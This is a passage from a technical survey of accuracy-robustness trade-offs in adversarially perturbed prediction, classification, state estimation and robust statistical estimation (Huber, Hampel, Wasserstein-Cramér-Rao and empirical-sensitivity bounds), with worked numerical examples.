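Bahmani (2024), in *A Fundamental Accuracy–Robustness Trade-off in Regression and Classification*, bounds the sum of the standard risk R(f) and the adversarial risk Rε(f) of a predictor f. For regression he takes half the squared error as the loss. Let Lε(f) be the average squared change that an attacker can cause in the prediction:

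Lε(f) = E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of (f(X + δ) − f(X))² ]

Let Y and Y′ be two independent draws of the target at the same input, such as the diameters of two tumours that produce the same scan. Then

R(f) + Rε(f) ≥ (1/6)·max{ Lε(f), E(Y − Y′)² }

The proof needs only one fact about four numbers. The difference u − u′ is the sum of u − v, v − v′ and v′ − u′, and the square of a sum of three terms is at most three times the sum of their squares. Hence

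½(u − v)² + ½(u′ − v′)² + ½(v − v′)² ≥ (u − u′)²/6

To get the part of the bound with Lε(f), we set u = f(X), u′ = f(X + δ) and v = v′ = Y. The third term vanishes, and the other two are the losses without and with the attack. We then choose the worst δ and average. For the noise part, we set u and u′ to the targets Y and Y′, v and v′ to the predictions, and δ to 0.

Both parts can be improved. When v = v′, only two differences remain, so the factor 3 becomes 2 and the constant 1/6 rises to 1/4. For the noise part, neither risk can be below R*, the lowest possible standard risk, so their sum is at least 2R* = E Var(Y|X). Bahmani's noise term is only a third of this bound, since E(Y − Y′)² = 2·E Var(Y|X).

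One can even add the two parts instead of taking the larger. For any predictions a and b,

½(a − Y)² + ½(b − Y)² = ¼(a − b)² + (Y − (a + b)/2)²

Suppose the attacker picks the δ that changes the prediction most, without looking at Y. The midpoint (a + b)/2 then depends only on X, so its mean squared distance from Y is at least E Var(Y|X). An attacker who also knows Y can do no less damage, and therefore

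R(f) + Rε(f) ≥ ¼·Lε(f) + 2R*

None of these bounds shows that a smooth predictor must be less accurate. A predictor that always guesses the average has Lε(f) = 0, so the last bound reduces to 2R*, although the predictor's error may be far larger. A loss of accuracy follows only if every nearly optimal predictor changes a lot within distance ε, as Bahmani notes, and this needs a separate proof for each distribution. For noisy features, the van Trees inequality provides this step through the average slope of the target.

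Bahmani's version for classification counts wrong labels. If an input lies within ε of the decision boundary, an attacker can change its label, and the old and new labels cannot both be right. The two error rates therefore add up to at least the share of inputs within ε of the boundary. In the example of Tsipras and colleagues, this share is 99.9% for the classifier that averages the 10,000 weak coordinates, so its error rates must add up to at least 0.999. They actually add up to 1.000, so the bound is almost exact for this classifier. However, Tsipras and colleagues proved that every accurate classifier is fragile, and the bound does not show this.

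### How large an attack linear regression can withstand

In linear regression, one can check whether accurate predictors are smooth. Let Y = θ*·X + noise, where the noise has standard deviation σ, and consider predictors of the form θ·X. An attack of size ε changes the prediction by up to ε‖θ‖*, where ‖θ‖* is the Euclidean length of θ for ℓ2 attacks and the sum of the absolute values of its weights for ℓ∞ attacks.

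Let S be the standard deviation of θ*·X, and suppose it is much larger than σ. An accurate θ must produce predictions with a standard deviation close to S. Let λ* be the largest possible ratio of the variance of θ·X to ‖θ‖*². Every accurate θ then has ‖θ‖* of at least about S/√λ*, and an attack can move its prediction by about εS/√λ*. Once this is much larger than σ, no linear predictor keeps both risks near the noise level. Bahmani's threshold for ε is therefore of order

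√λ*·σ/S

For ℓ2 attacks on inputs whose covariance matrix is the identity, λ* = 1 and the threshold is σ/S. For ℓ∞ attacks on the same inputs, the ratio ranges from 1/d, when all the weights have equal size, to 1, when only one weight is nonzero. Bahmani sets λ* = 1/d and concludes that robustness fails for ε beyond the order of d^(−1/2), but this limit holds only when the target depends on most of the coordinates.

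The difference is large in high dimensions. With d = 10,000 and S = 1, an ℓ∞ attack with ε = 0.05 moves the best prediction by 0.05 if the target depends on one coordinate with weight 1, and by 5 if it depends on all 10,000 coordinates with weight 0.01 each. In the second case, any linear predictor whose mean squared error is within 0.25 of the minimum has absolute weights that add up to at least 50, so the attack moves its prediction by at least 2.5.

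*Precise Accuracy / Robustness Tradeoffs in Regression* (Dohmatob and Scetbon, 2024) covers the cases in between. With s equal nonzero weights and unit-variance inputs, its threshold for the size of ℓ∞ attacks is s^(−1/2), regardless of the total number of coordinates. Above this threshold, no linear predictor has a much lower adversarial risk than always predicting zero.

### The exact curve for Gaussian regression

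When the inputs and the noise are Gaussian, the adversarial risk has an exact formula. The worst attack adds ε‖θ‖* to the absolute size of every error. With squared error as the loss, now without the factor ½,

adversarial risk = R + 2√(2/π)·ε‖θ‖*·√R + ε²‖θ‖*²

because the average absolute value of a Gaussian error with variance R is √(2/π)·√R. Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020), in *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*, used this formula for ℓ2 attacks on inputs with identity covariance to find the best combinations of the two risks. Every optimal linear predictor is a shrunken copy of the true weights, θ = kθ* with k between 0 and 1.

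The table applies their formulas to the setting they plot, in which S = σ = 1 and ε = 0.5.

| Weights as a fraction of the true ones | Standard risk | Adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.05 |
| 0.9 | 1.01 | 1.93 |
| 0.8 | 1.04 | 1.85 |
| 0.52 | 1.23 | 1.76 |
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The adversarial risk is lowest at k = 0.52, and going further raises both risks. Bahmani's inequality is very loose here. For the true weights, half the sum of the two risks is 1.52, compared with 0.33 for his bound and 1.06 for the version that adds the two parts.

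This curve assumes the designer knows the distribution. With limited training data, adversarial training can lower both risks. Its loss depends on the absolute error plus ε times the length of θ, so it discourages large weights, much as ordinary regularisation does. Javanmard and colleagues find that when there are fewer training examples than weights, small and moderate values of ε reduce the standard risk. With ten examples per weight, the standard risk stays almost flat as ε first increases, then rises quickly. As the number of examples per weight grows, adversarial training approaches the exact curve.

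### Why a small gain in robustness is cheap

In the table, shrinking the weights by 10% raises the standard risk by 1% and lowers the adversarial risk by about 6%. The standard risk has zero slope at its minimum, k = 1, so a small change in k raises it only at second order. The adversarial risk is not at a minimum there, so shrinking the weights lowers it at first order.

Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2019), in *A Fundamental Performance Limitation for Adversarial Classification*, prove a result of this kind for classifiers. A single measurement x comes from one of two classes, and the classifier divides the line at one or more boundaries y. Its accuracy A(y; θ) also depends on the parameters θ of the two distributions, such as their means and standard deviations. The attacker changes these parameters rather than individual inputs. The sensitivity of the classifier is the largest rate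 at which any one parameter can change its accuracy:

S(y; θ) = max over j of |∂A/∂θⱼ|

At the most accurate boundary y*, the derivative ∂A/∂y is zero. This remains true as the distributions change, because y* moves with them. Differentiating the equation ∂A/∂y = 0 with respect to θⱼ gives

∂²A/∂y∂θⱼ = −(∂²A/∂y²)·(∂y*/∂θⱼ)

The left-hand side is, up to sign, the slope of the sensitivity in y. It is nonzero if the best boundary moves when θⱼ changes and the accuracy has nonzero curvature at that boundary. Moving the boundary a distance t in the right direction then lowers the sensitivity in proportion to t and the accuracy in proportion to t².

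In their example, the two classes are Gaussian and equally common. The first has mean 0 and standard deviation 9, and the second has mean 9 and standard deviation 4. The classifier assigns x to the second class if x lies between two boundaries. The last column shows the accuracy after the second class's standard deviation rises from 4 to 7. The middle row is for a classifier halfway between the two they tested, and its values follow from their formulas.

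| Boundaries | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Accuracy after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.65 and 18.78 | 78.9% | 0.033 | 68.6% |
| 2.74 and 19.69 | 78.6% | 0.027 | 69.2% |
| 1.83 and 20.60 | 77.7% | 0.020 | 69.5% |

Half the reduction in sensitivity lowers accuracy by 0.3 points, and the full reduction lowers it by 1.25. The benefit is also small. When the distribution shifts, most of the loss in accuracy is common to both tested classifiers, and the less sensitive one ends up 0.9 points more accurate.

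The theorem concerns one fixed pair of distributions, but accuracy and robustness can improve together across different problems. Al Makdah and colleagues show that when two equally common Gaussian classes with the same variance move further apart, the best classifier becomes both more accurate and less sensitive.

In *Accuracy Prevents Robustness in Perception-based Control*, Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2019) find the same trade-off in control. They consider a vehicle that estimates its state from camera measurements. The Kalman filter is the most accurate linear method when the designer knows the noise levels. They define a filter's sensitivity as the rate at which its mean squared error rises with the variance of the measurement noise. They prove that the lowest possible sensitivity falls steadily as the permitted error increases, from the Kalman filter at one end to a filter that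 ignores the camera at the other.

In a one-step version, suppose the position has variance 1 and the camera adds noise of variance 1. The best estimate multiplies the measurement by 0.5 and has an error of 0.50. Multiplying by 0.4 instead raises the error to 0.52 but reduces the sensitivity from 0.25 to 0.16. If the noise variance turns out to be 2, the error is 0.75 with a multiplier of 0.5 and 0.68 with a multiplier of 0.4.

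This sensitivity is an average over random noise, as the control paper acknowledges, not the effect of the worst perturbation. *Adversarial Tradeoffs in Robust State Estimation* (Zhang, Lee and colleagues, 2021) also points out that the result proves a trade-off exists without measuring how severe it is. Zhang, Lee and colleagues let the attacker add a perturbation of limited size to the measurements themselves, and bound the resulting rise in error from above and below. Their bounds predict a worse trade-off when the measurements reveal little about the state, because an accurate estimator must then react strongly to small differences between measurements. In the one-step example, an attack with ε = 0.5 raises the two errors to 0.84 and 0.79.

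### When the most accurate boundary is also the most robust

The first-order argument fails if the sensitivity is also at a minimum at the most accurate boundary. This happens for two Gaussian classes with equal variance if the attacker can shift only one mean at a time. Let p₀ and p₁ be the shares of the two classes and f₀ and f₁ their densities. For a boundary at y, accuracy changes with the two means at rates p₀f₀(y) and p₁f₁(y) in absolute value, and the most accurate boundary is where these rates are equal. If this point lies between the means, moving the boundary either way raises one of the rates and therefore the sensitivity. The theorem excludes such cases by assuming that a single parameter has the largest effect. Al Makdah and colleagues give another example, in which two parameters have equally large effects and the trade-off disappears.

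An ordinary adversarial attack, by contrast, pushes both classes towards the boundary at once, so the relevant rate is the sum p₀f₀(y) + p₁f₁(y). At the best boundary, this sum has a nonzero slope unless the classes are equally common. The exact results for Gaussian classes show the same dependence on class balance.

Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020), in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, consider classes with means μ and −μ and identity covariance, under ℓ2 attacks with ε smaller than the length of μ. Let π be the share of the positive class and q = log((1 − π)/π). The classifier with the lowest adversarial risk reports the sign of

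(1 − ε/‖μ‖)·(x·μ) − q/2

With ε = 0, this is the classifier with the lowest standard risk. An attack has the same effect as moving each mean towards the other by ε. If the classes are equally common, q = 0 and the boundary stays halfway between the means, so robustness does not reduce accuracy. If one class is rarer, the boundary moves towards its mean and the classifier predicts that class less often.

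Suppose 20% of tumours are malignant, ‖μ‖ = 1 and ε = 0.5.

| Classifier | Error rate, no attack | Error rate under attack | Malignant cases missed, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest standard risk | 11.2% | 20.8% | 38% |
| Lowest adversarial risk | 13.7% | 18.6% | 65% |
| Always predicts benign | 20.0% | 20.0% | 100% |

The robust classifier loses 2.5 points of accuracy on unchanged scans and gains 2.2 points under attack. Nearly all the extra errors are missed malignant tumours, so most of the harm isn't visible in the overall figures. Under attack, the classifier that is most accurate on unchanged scans does worse than one that doesn't use the scan at all.

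These trade-offs apply to every classifier, including neural networks of any size. An attack takes the region where a class gets the wrong label and extends it by ε in every direction. Among all regions with the same probability under a Gaussian, a half-space gains the least probability when extended this way. Dobriban and colleagues combine this fact with the Neyman-Pearson lemma, which identifies the most powerful test between two distributions, to show that for any classifier, some linear classifier is at least as good by both measures.

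The result depends on the type of attack and the number of classes. Under ℓ∞ attacks, the best linear classifier subtracts ε from the size of each coordinate of μ and drops any coordinate smaller than ε. The boundary can therefore change even when the classes are equally common, as it does for the weak coordinates in the distribution of Tsipras and colleagues. With three classes in a row, the best classifier under attack may never predict the middle class, and a small change in the parameters can cause an abrupt switch to such a rule.

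The balanced case shows that a classifier can be adversarially robust without having low Fisher information. With ‖μ‖ = 1 and ε = 0.5, the sharp threshold halfway between the means has the lowest possible error rate both without an attack (15.9%) and under attack (30.9%), yet its average sensitivity is infinite. By the van Trees bound, any feature with finite sensitivity loses some accuracy on this distribution, because the probability of the positive label rises steadily from one class to the other. This loss comes from adding noise, and a deterministic classifier avoids it without becoming easier to attack. The example also shows that a lower bound on the sum of the two risks is not by itself evidence of a trade-off, since the two error rates cannot sum to less than 46.8% even though the same threshold minimizes both.

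### An uncertainty relation for the loss

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On The Uncertainty Principle of Neural Networks*, claim that accuracy and robustness conflict in every network, by analogy with the position and momentum of a quantum particle. Fix a label, such as "car", and let ℓ(x) be the network's loss for that label at image x. Divide ℓ by a constant so that its square integrates to 1 over all images, and call the result ψ. Then ψ² is a probability density over images. For pixel i, they define two spreads, which for a real-valued loss amount to

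σₓ² = ∫ (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ)²·ψ(x)² dx

σₚ² = ∫ (∂ψ/∂xᵢ)² dx

where x̄ᵢ is the mean of pixel i under ψ². The uncertainty relation is

σₓ·σₚ ≥ ½

The proof starts with the integral of (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ)·ψ·∂ψ/∂xᵢ over all images. Integration by parts shows that this integral is −½, provided that ψ vanishes at the edges. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, its square, ¼, is at most σₓ²σₚ². Since 4σₚ² is the Fisher information of the density ψ² about the position of pixel i, the variance of a density is at least one over its Fisher information. This is the van Trees bound for a feature of pure noise.

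The mathematics is correct when the edge condition holds, but neither spread measures what the argument depends on. Zhang and colleagues take a small σₓ as a sign of accuracy because it would help keep the classes apart. But ψ² is large where the loss for "car" is large. In an accurate network, that happens on images of other things and on arrays of pixels that resemble no photograph, so the spread of ψ² is not directly related to the share of cars that the network recognises.

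They take a large σₚ as a sign of vulnerability, because attacks follow the gradient of the loss. However, σₚ averages the squared gradient over all possible images, including those that never occur in the data. Suppose the inputs are −1 and 1, one for each class, and the loss for one label rises linearly from 0 to 1 across an interval of width h around zero. The integral of its squared slope over that interval is 1/h, so σₚ grows without limit as h shrinks. The classifier is still perfectly accurate and withstands any perturbation up to almost 1.

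The relation also depends on the edge condition, which real pixel values may not meet. For example, if the loss is constant for a pixel between 0 and 1, then σₚ = 0 and the product of the two spreads is zero. When the relation holds, it applies to any function with a suitable integral, including the loss of an untrained network, so it cannot explain why training makes networks fragile.

They trained ordinary networks for different lengths of time and attacked them with four steps of PGD. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results for ε = 8/255 after 1 and 50 passes through the training data.

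| Network | Test accuracy, 1 pass | Test accuracy, 50 passes | Under attack, 1 pass | Under attack, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNet | 45.7% | 63.1% | 12.5% | 2.9% |
| ResNet | 70.4% | 86.9% | 10.7% | 1.5% |
| GoogLeNet | 67.7% | 86.6% | 10.6% | 0.1% |

Accuracy rose and robustness fell in all three networks, although the ResNet improved on both measures between the first and fifth passes. On MNIST with ε = 0.1, two of three networks improved on both measures over 50 passes, with one reaching 99.6% accuracy without an attack and 98.3% under attack. Zhang and colleagues attribute such cases to the network not having reached the lower bound yet. They report accuracies rather than the two spreads, so readers cannot tell how close any network was to the bound, and the explanation is consistent with both a trade-off and an improvement on both measures.

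The CIFAR-10 collapse is also specific to ordinary training. The adversarially trained network that Yang and colleagues tested kept about half of its accuracy under attack at almost the same ε. The uncertainty relation applies equally to both networks, so it does not explain the difference.

### A ceiling on capability plus robustness

Vision-language-action models control robots by turning a camera image and a written instruction into a movement. They are fragile too: attacks with ε = 16/255 reduce the success rate of one such model, OpenVLA-7B, from 95% to below 5% on a standard set of tasks. Tai (2026), in *Capability and Robustness Cannot Both Be Free*, offers a theoretical limit for these models. Let A be the model's action, Ã its action under attack, A* the expert's action and X̃ the attacked input. Tai defines capability as I(A*; A) and robustness as I(A; Ã) − I(A; δ), and proves that

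capability + robustness ≤ H(A*) + I(X; X̃)

The proof bounds each term separately. Capability cannot exceed H(A*), the entropy of the expert's action. Robustness cannot exceed I(X; X̃), because each action depends only on its own input and the subtracted term is never negative. Adding these bounds does not show a trade-off, where one term must fall as the other rises. Tai's conditions for equality require both terms to reach their bounds together.

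The bound is also too loose to rule out a perfect model. For OpenVLA, H(A*) is about 26 nats and I(X; X̃) is about 5,000 at ε = 4/255. A model that always chose the expert's action, with or without an attack, would have a capability of 26 and a robustness of at most 26. Their sum, at most 52 nats, is about 1% of the total allowed. A tighter version, which uses the information that passes through the model's image encoder, still allows 86 to 142 nats at ε = 8/255. Tai reports no violations in 308 tests, but a model that gave up no accuracy for robustness would also produce no violations.

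## Estimators computed from corrupted or perturbed data sets

So far the attacker has changed one input, such as a scan, to a fixed predictor. Errors can also enter the measurements used to compute an estimate or train a model. The goal is then to protect an estimate that depends on many data points.

Suppose a laboratory takes n readings X₁, …, Xₙ of one tumour's diameter θ, each with a random error of standard deviation 1 mm, and combines them into an estimate θ̂. An attacker or a clerical mistake may replace a fraction η of the readings with arbitrary numbers, or an imprecise instrument may add a little noise to every reading. The median is robust to replaced readings, while the mean averages out small noise well.

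### Huber's least informative distribution

In 1964, Peter Huber modeled replaced readings by drawing each error from a standard normal distribution with probability 1 − η and from an unknown symmetric distribution H otherwise. If 1% of the errors have a standard deviation of 10, the variance of the sample mean rises from 1/n to 1.99/n. The variance has no upper limit, because H can be arbitrarily spread out.

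Huber looked for the estimator with the lowest asymptotic variance under the worst possible H. The asymptotic variance is n times the variance of the estimate when n is large. If the errors have density f, each reading has Fisher information

I(F) = E[(f′/f)²]

about θ, and by the Cramér-Rao inequality the asymptotic variance is at least 1/I(F). The distribution F with the least Fisher information therefore sets a limit on what any estimator can guarantee.

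That distribution has the density

- (1 − η)·φ(x) for |x| ≤ k
- (1 − η)·φ(k)·exp(−k(|x| − k)) for |x| > k

where φ is the standard normal density and the choice of k makes the total probability 1. All the contamination lies beyond ±k, in tails that fall off exponentially. Extremely distant errors would do less harm, because they are easy to recognise as errors.

The score of this density equals x between −k and k, and stays at k or −k outside. Write ψ(x) for this clipped version of x. The maximum likelihood estimate is the θ̂ at which the clipped residuals add up to zero:

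Σ ψ(Xᵢ − θ̂) = 0

For the readings 20.5, 21, 21.5, 22 and 57, the mean is 28.4 and Huber's estimate with k = 1.4 is 21.6. If the last reading were 570, the mean would be 131, but Huber's estimate would still be 21.6.

The asymptotic variance of such an estimator is E[ψ²]/(E[ψ′])², where ψ acts on the errors. Contamination does the most damage when it makes ψ² as large as possible, which is k², and adds nothing to E[ψ′]. Both happen when it lies entirely beyond ±k, as it does in the least informative distribution. The variance of Huber's estimator therefore never exceeds the Cramér-Rao bound for that distribution, so no other estimator has a better guarantee. With Z standard normal, the guaranteed value is

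1/((1 − η)·P(|Z| ≤ k))

The table gives asymptotic variances calculated from these formulas. With clean data, the mean has a value of 1 and the median 1.571.

| Contamination η | Cut-off k | Huber's estimator, worst case | Huber's estimator, clean data | Median, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.945 | 1.065 | 1.012 | 1.603 |
| 5% | 1.399 | 1.256 | 1.047 | 1.740 |
| 10% | 1.140 | 1.490 | 1.081 | 1.939 |

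Protection against 5% contamination raises the variance by only 4.7% when the data turn out to be clean.

If H is not symmetric, bias can exceed random error. For example, if 5% of readings are far too high and none are too low, the median of a large sample settles 0.066 above the true value. With 10,000 readings, its standard deviation is only about 0.013, so most of the error is bias, which more data will not remove. Fraiman, Yohai and Zamar allow asymmetric contamination in *Optimal Robust M-Estimates of Location*. They minimise measures that combine bias and variance, and obtain confidence intervals with the shortest guaranteed length in large samples.

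### Hampel's cap on influence

Huber fixed the amount of contamination in advance. Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, studied what essentially amounts to the first derivative of an estimator. Let T(F) be the value that the estimator approaches in large samples from F, and let δₓ be a distribution that always gives the value x. The influence function is

IF(x) = lim as h → 0 of [T((1 − h)F + hδₓ) − T(F)]/h

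Adding one reading at x to a large sample of size n moves the estimate by about IF(x)/n, where IF is the estimator's influence function. For standard normal errors, the mean has IF(x) = x, while the median has IF(x) = √(π/2) ≈ 1.25 for positive x and −√(π/2) for negative x.

Under suitable conditions, the average of IF² is the asymptotic variance. If the estimator approaches θ for every θ, the covariance of IF with the score is 1, as in the Cramér-Rao proof. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality again gives a variance of at least one over the Fisher information, with equality only if IF is proportional to the score. For the normal mean, the score is x, which is unbounded, so an estimator can attain the Cramér-Rao bound only if a single reading can move it arbitrarily far.

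In his 1967 dissertation, Hampel had already asked how small the variance can be if |IF(x)| never exceeds a cap K. He called the largest value of |IF(x)| the gross-error sensitivity. A set of course notes, *Optimally Bounding the GES (Hampel's Problem)* (2015), gives a short proof of the answer. For any constant b, the condition E[IF(X)·X] = 1 implies

E[(IF(X) − bX)²] = E[IF(X)²] − 2b + b²

Minimising the variance is therefore the same as keeping IF(x) as close as possible to the line bx. Under the cap, the best choice follows the line until it reaches K and then stays flat. This is the influence function of Huber's estimator with a cut-off c that satisfies

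K = c/P(|Z| ≤ c)

The cap K cannot be below √(π/2), or about 1.253, because the condition above requires 1 ≤ K·E|X|, and a standard normal variable has E|X| = √(2/π), or about 0.798. The median attains this minimum.

| Cap on influence K | Least asymptotic variance |
|---|---|
| 1.253 | 1.571 |
| 1.3 | 1.275 |
| 1.5 | 1.092 |
| 2 | 1.014 |
| No cap | 1 |

Raising the cap slightly above its minimum removes about half of the median's excess variance. Lowering the cap the last small step to its minimum therefore adds far more variance than any other step of the same size, as in the earlier trade-offs between accuracy and sensitivity.

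The course notes also explain why Huber and Hampel arrived at the same estimators. For a nondecreasing ψ, let V be the variance on clean data and K the largest influence. The worst variance under contamination is then

V/(1 − η) + η·K²/(1 − η)²

Minimising this sum penalises large influence, whereas Hampel set a limit on it. For Huber's estimator at η = 5%, V is 1.047 and K is 1.669, so the sum is 1.102 + 0.154 = 1.256, as in the first table.

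### The Wasserstein-Cramér-Rao bound

Small errors in every reading are a different problem. García Trillos, Jaffe and Sen (2025), in *Wasserstein-Cramér-Rao Theory of Unbiased Estimation*, measure an estimator's response to them by

S = E[ Σ (∂θ̂/∂Xᵢ)² ]

They call S the sensitivity, but "noise sensitivity" avoids confusion with Φ(T|X). If every reading receives independent noise with a small standard deviation ε, the root-mean-square change in the estimate is about ε√S. If the laboratory adds its own Gaussian noise to the estimate and publishes T = θ̂ + σZ, the sensitivity of T to the whole data set is Φ = S/σ².

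Their lower bound on S uses a new measure of information, W(θ). Imagine increasing θ slightly, by t, and moving each data point so that the points follow the new distribution. Among all ways of doing this, take the one with the smallest mean squared movement. If it moves a point at x by t·v(x), then

W(θ) = E[v(X)²]

If θ is the centre of the distribution, every point moves by t, so v = 1 and W = 1. If the data are uniform between 0 and θ, each point moves in proportion to its value, so v(x) = x/θ and W = 1/3.

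Now let θ̂ be an unbiased estimator of some function χ(θ). When θ increases by t, the average estimate must change by about t·χ′(θ). Moving all the data points produces the same change, so

χ′(θ) = E[ Σ (∂θ̂/∂Xᵢ)·v(Xᵢ) ]

By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, χ′(θ)² is at most S times n·W(θ), which gives the Wasserstein-Cramér-Rao bound:

S ≥ χ′(θ)²/(n·W(θ))

Fisher information measures how much the probabilities of fixed data points change with θ, while W(θ) measures how far the points have to move. The corresponding distance between distributions is the Wasserstein distance, defined by the least mean squared movement needed to turn one into the other. The bound requires data with a density, an estimator without jumps and some further regularity. Unlike the classical inequality, it applies even when the range of the data depends on θ, as in the uniform example.

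The bound is exact when ∂θ̂/∂Xᵢ is proportional to v(Xᵢ) for every data point. Since the estimator cannot depend on the unknown θ, v(x) must equal the derivative of a fixed function g(x) times a factor depending on θ. The average of the g(Xᵢ) then attains the bound as an estimator of its expected value. When θ is the centre of a distribution, v is constant, so the sample mean attains the bound. For uniform data between 0 and θ, v is proportional to the derivative of x², so the average of the squares attains the bound as an estimator of its expected value, θ²/3.

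García Trillos and colleagues compare two familiar estimators of θ itself in the uniform case and derive a new one, which weights the i-th smallest reading in proportion to 2i − 1. The last row gives the new estimator's large-sample variance, calculated from its formula.

| Estimator of θ | Variance | Noise sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Largest reading | about θ²/n² | 1 |
| Twice the mean | θ²/(3n) | 4/n |
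| Weighted average | about θ²/(5n) | about 3/n |

The largest reading is the maximum likelihood estimate and by far the most precise on clean data, but its error includes the full noise of that one reading. The weighted average reaches the lower bound of 3/n in large samples and is more accurate than twice the mean in both columns.

An estimator that is less sensitive to noise can still have a larger total error. With n = 100, θ = 1 and noise of standard deviation 0.001, the noise changes the largest reading by about 0.001 and twice the mean by only 0.0002. But on clean data the largest reading has a standard deviation of about 0.01, compared with 0.058 for twice the mean, so it is still much more accurate. If the noise stays the same size as n grows, twice the mean eventually becomes more accurate, because only averaging reduces the effect of the noise.

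The paper's other example is estimating the centre of a Laplace distribution with density ½·exp(−|x − θ|). The median has a variance of about 1/n, half that of the mean. Its noise sensitivity is 1 for odd n and 1/2 for even n, because it depends on only one or two readings. The mean's noise sensitivity is 1/n by the paper's definition, since each of the n derivatives is 1/n. The paper prints 2/n, which is inconsistent with its result that the mean attains the lower bound, here 1/n.

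The median's constant noise sensitivity applies only to extremely small noise. With 1,001 readings, neighbouring values near the centre are about 0.002 apart. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 reorders many readings, and their effects partly cancel. A rough calculation gives a typical change of 0.013 in the median, rather than the 0.1 expected from constant sensitivity, and 0.003 in the mean. Once the noise exceeds the gaps between readings, averaging therefore reduces its effect on the median too, though less than on the mean.

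The noise sensitivity S also predicts the effect of a small coordinated attack. If an attacker can move the whole data set by a root-mean-square Euclidean distance of ε, the worst average absolute error rises by ε√S to first order, which is ε/√n for the mean. If the attacker can instead move each reading by ε in the same direction, the mean moves by the full ε, however large n is, while independent noise of that size moves it by only ε/√n.

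When no estimator attains the bound exactly, one can choose the θ whose distribution is closest to the data in Wasserstein distance. García Trillos and colleagues prove that this estimator reaches the bound in large samples under suitable conditions, which may be hard to check when each data point has several coordinates.

### Empirical sensitivity

This bound again applies only to unbiased estimators of θ, so a biased estimator can be less sensitive to noise than the bound allows. For example, multiplying the sample mean by 0.9 reduces its noise sensitivity by 19%. In *Robust Statistical Estimators with Bounded Empirical Sensitivity*, Iverson, Kamath and colleagues (2026) instead assume that the estimator has low error, and ask how far it must move when someone replaces some of the data.

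The data are n points with d coordinates each, drawn from a Gaussian with unknown mean μ and identity covariance. An attacker sees the data set and replaces up to ηn of the points. The empirical sensitivity of an estimator is the root mean square, over random clean data sets, of the largest change the attacker can cause in the estimate. Classical robustness analysis instead bounds the distance between the corrupted estimate and the true mean, which can be much larger than the change the attacker causes. For example, if the attacker replaces one point, the usual error guarantee for the median limits its change only to order 1/√n, although the actual change is of order 1/n.

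The sample mean has a mean squared error of d/n. The theorem covers every estimator whose mean squared error is at most a constant multiple of d/n for every μ. If n is large enough, the empirical sensitivity of such an estimator for some μ is at least of order

η + √(ηd/n)

The first term arises because an accurate estimator has to follow changes in the true mean, and replaced data can imitate such a change. When ηn is at least of order log n, the proof uses two data sets, one with mean μ and one with a mean that is higher by η along one coordinate. Their points are drawn in pairs that match as often as possible, so the two points in a pair differ with probability about 0.4η. With n = 10,000 and η = 5%, about 200 pairs differ, while the attacker may replace 500 points. The attacker can therefore turn one data set into the other, and an accurate estimator's output must move by about η on average.

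In one dimension, this argument also gives a good constant. A shift of about 2.5η takes all the replacements the attacker is allowed, so when η is small and the sample is large, an accurate estimator must move by about 2.5η for some value of the mean. The median moves by the same amount. The smallest possible cap on influence also gives this number, because replacing a reading can change its influence from −1.253/n to 1.253/n.

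When ηn is at most of order √n, the number of differing pairs varies too much for this proof. The attacker instead adds a small amount δ to k = ηn randomly chosen readings. A genuine change in the mean that adds ηδ to all n readings raises the total by the same amount, kδ, and the two distributions are hard to tell apart. For example, if n = 10,000, k = 10, δ = 0.5 and the estimator has a standard deviation of 0.01, a genuine change of ηδ = 0.0005 must move the average estimate by about that much. The average estimates after the two kinds of change can differ by at most about 0.0002, so the attack moves the average estimate by at least about 0.0003.

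The second term, √(ηd/n), arises because an accurate estimator must vary from one clean data set to the next. If two means differ by 1/√n in one coordinate, the average estimate must typically move by about this much between them, so the Hammersley-Chapman-Robbins inequality gives a variance of at least order 1/n in that coordinate. Over d coordinates, the variance is at least of order d/n. The data can be divided into about 1/η blocks of ηn points each. By the Efron-Stein inequality, the variance is at most half the sum, over the blocks, of the mean squared change in the estimate when that block is replaced with fresh points from the same distribution. Replacing at least one of the blocks must therefore cause a mean squared change of at least order ηd/n.

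This second term arises even without malicious data. Replacing a random fraction η of the points with fresh draws from the same distribution changes the sample mean by √(2ηd/n) in root mean square. The first term disappears in this case because the fresh draws have the same mean as the original points.

Iverson and colleagues show that the bound is tight up to logarithmic factors, using a method from Chen, Ding, Majid and McKelvie. The method searches for all candidate clean data sets that differ from the observed one in at most ηn points and meet certain statistical conditions. With high probability, every candidate has nearly the same mean as the true clean data. Iverson and colleagues pick the candidate closest to the observed data, so if the data are uncorrupted, the estimate is the sample mean.

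The search takes too long to be practical. A faster method has an empirical sensitivity of order η + √(η√(d/n)). The table compares the terms for n = 10,000 and d = 100, without constants or logarithms. The error of the sample mean is 0.1.

| Points replaced | η | √(ηd/n) | √(η√(d/n)), faster method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.1 |

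Nobody knows whether a fast and accurate estimator can match the slower method. There is evidence against it for one broad class of algorithms, but only for recovering the mean of the clean data, which an accurate estimator of μ need not do.

In one dimension the median attains the right order, because √(η/n) is never larger than η when the attacker replaces at least one point. The coordinate-wise median does worse in many dimensions, because one replaced point can be extreme in every coordinate at once. With d = 100 and η = 1%, an attacker can move that estimate by at least about 0.125, several times the size of the lower bound's terms.

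### Minimax risk under a stability limit

The result on empirical sensitivity gives the minimum instability of an accurate estimator. It implies that a more stable estimator cannot have an error of order d/n for every μ, but it does not give the size of the error. In *Stability and Accuracy Trade-offs in Statistical Estimation*, Chakraborty, Luo and Barber (2026) set a limit on instability and look for the smallest error possible within it.

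An estimator has worst-case stability β if replacing one data point never changes the estimate by more than β, for any data set at all. If the estimator is itself random, the change is an average over its own randomness. The minimax risk under this limit is the lowest worst-case mean squared error:

R(β) = min over β-stable estimators of max over distributions of E‖θ̂ − θ‖²

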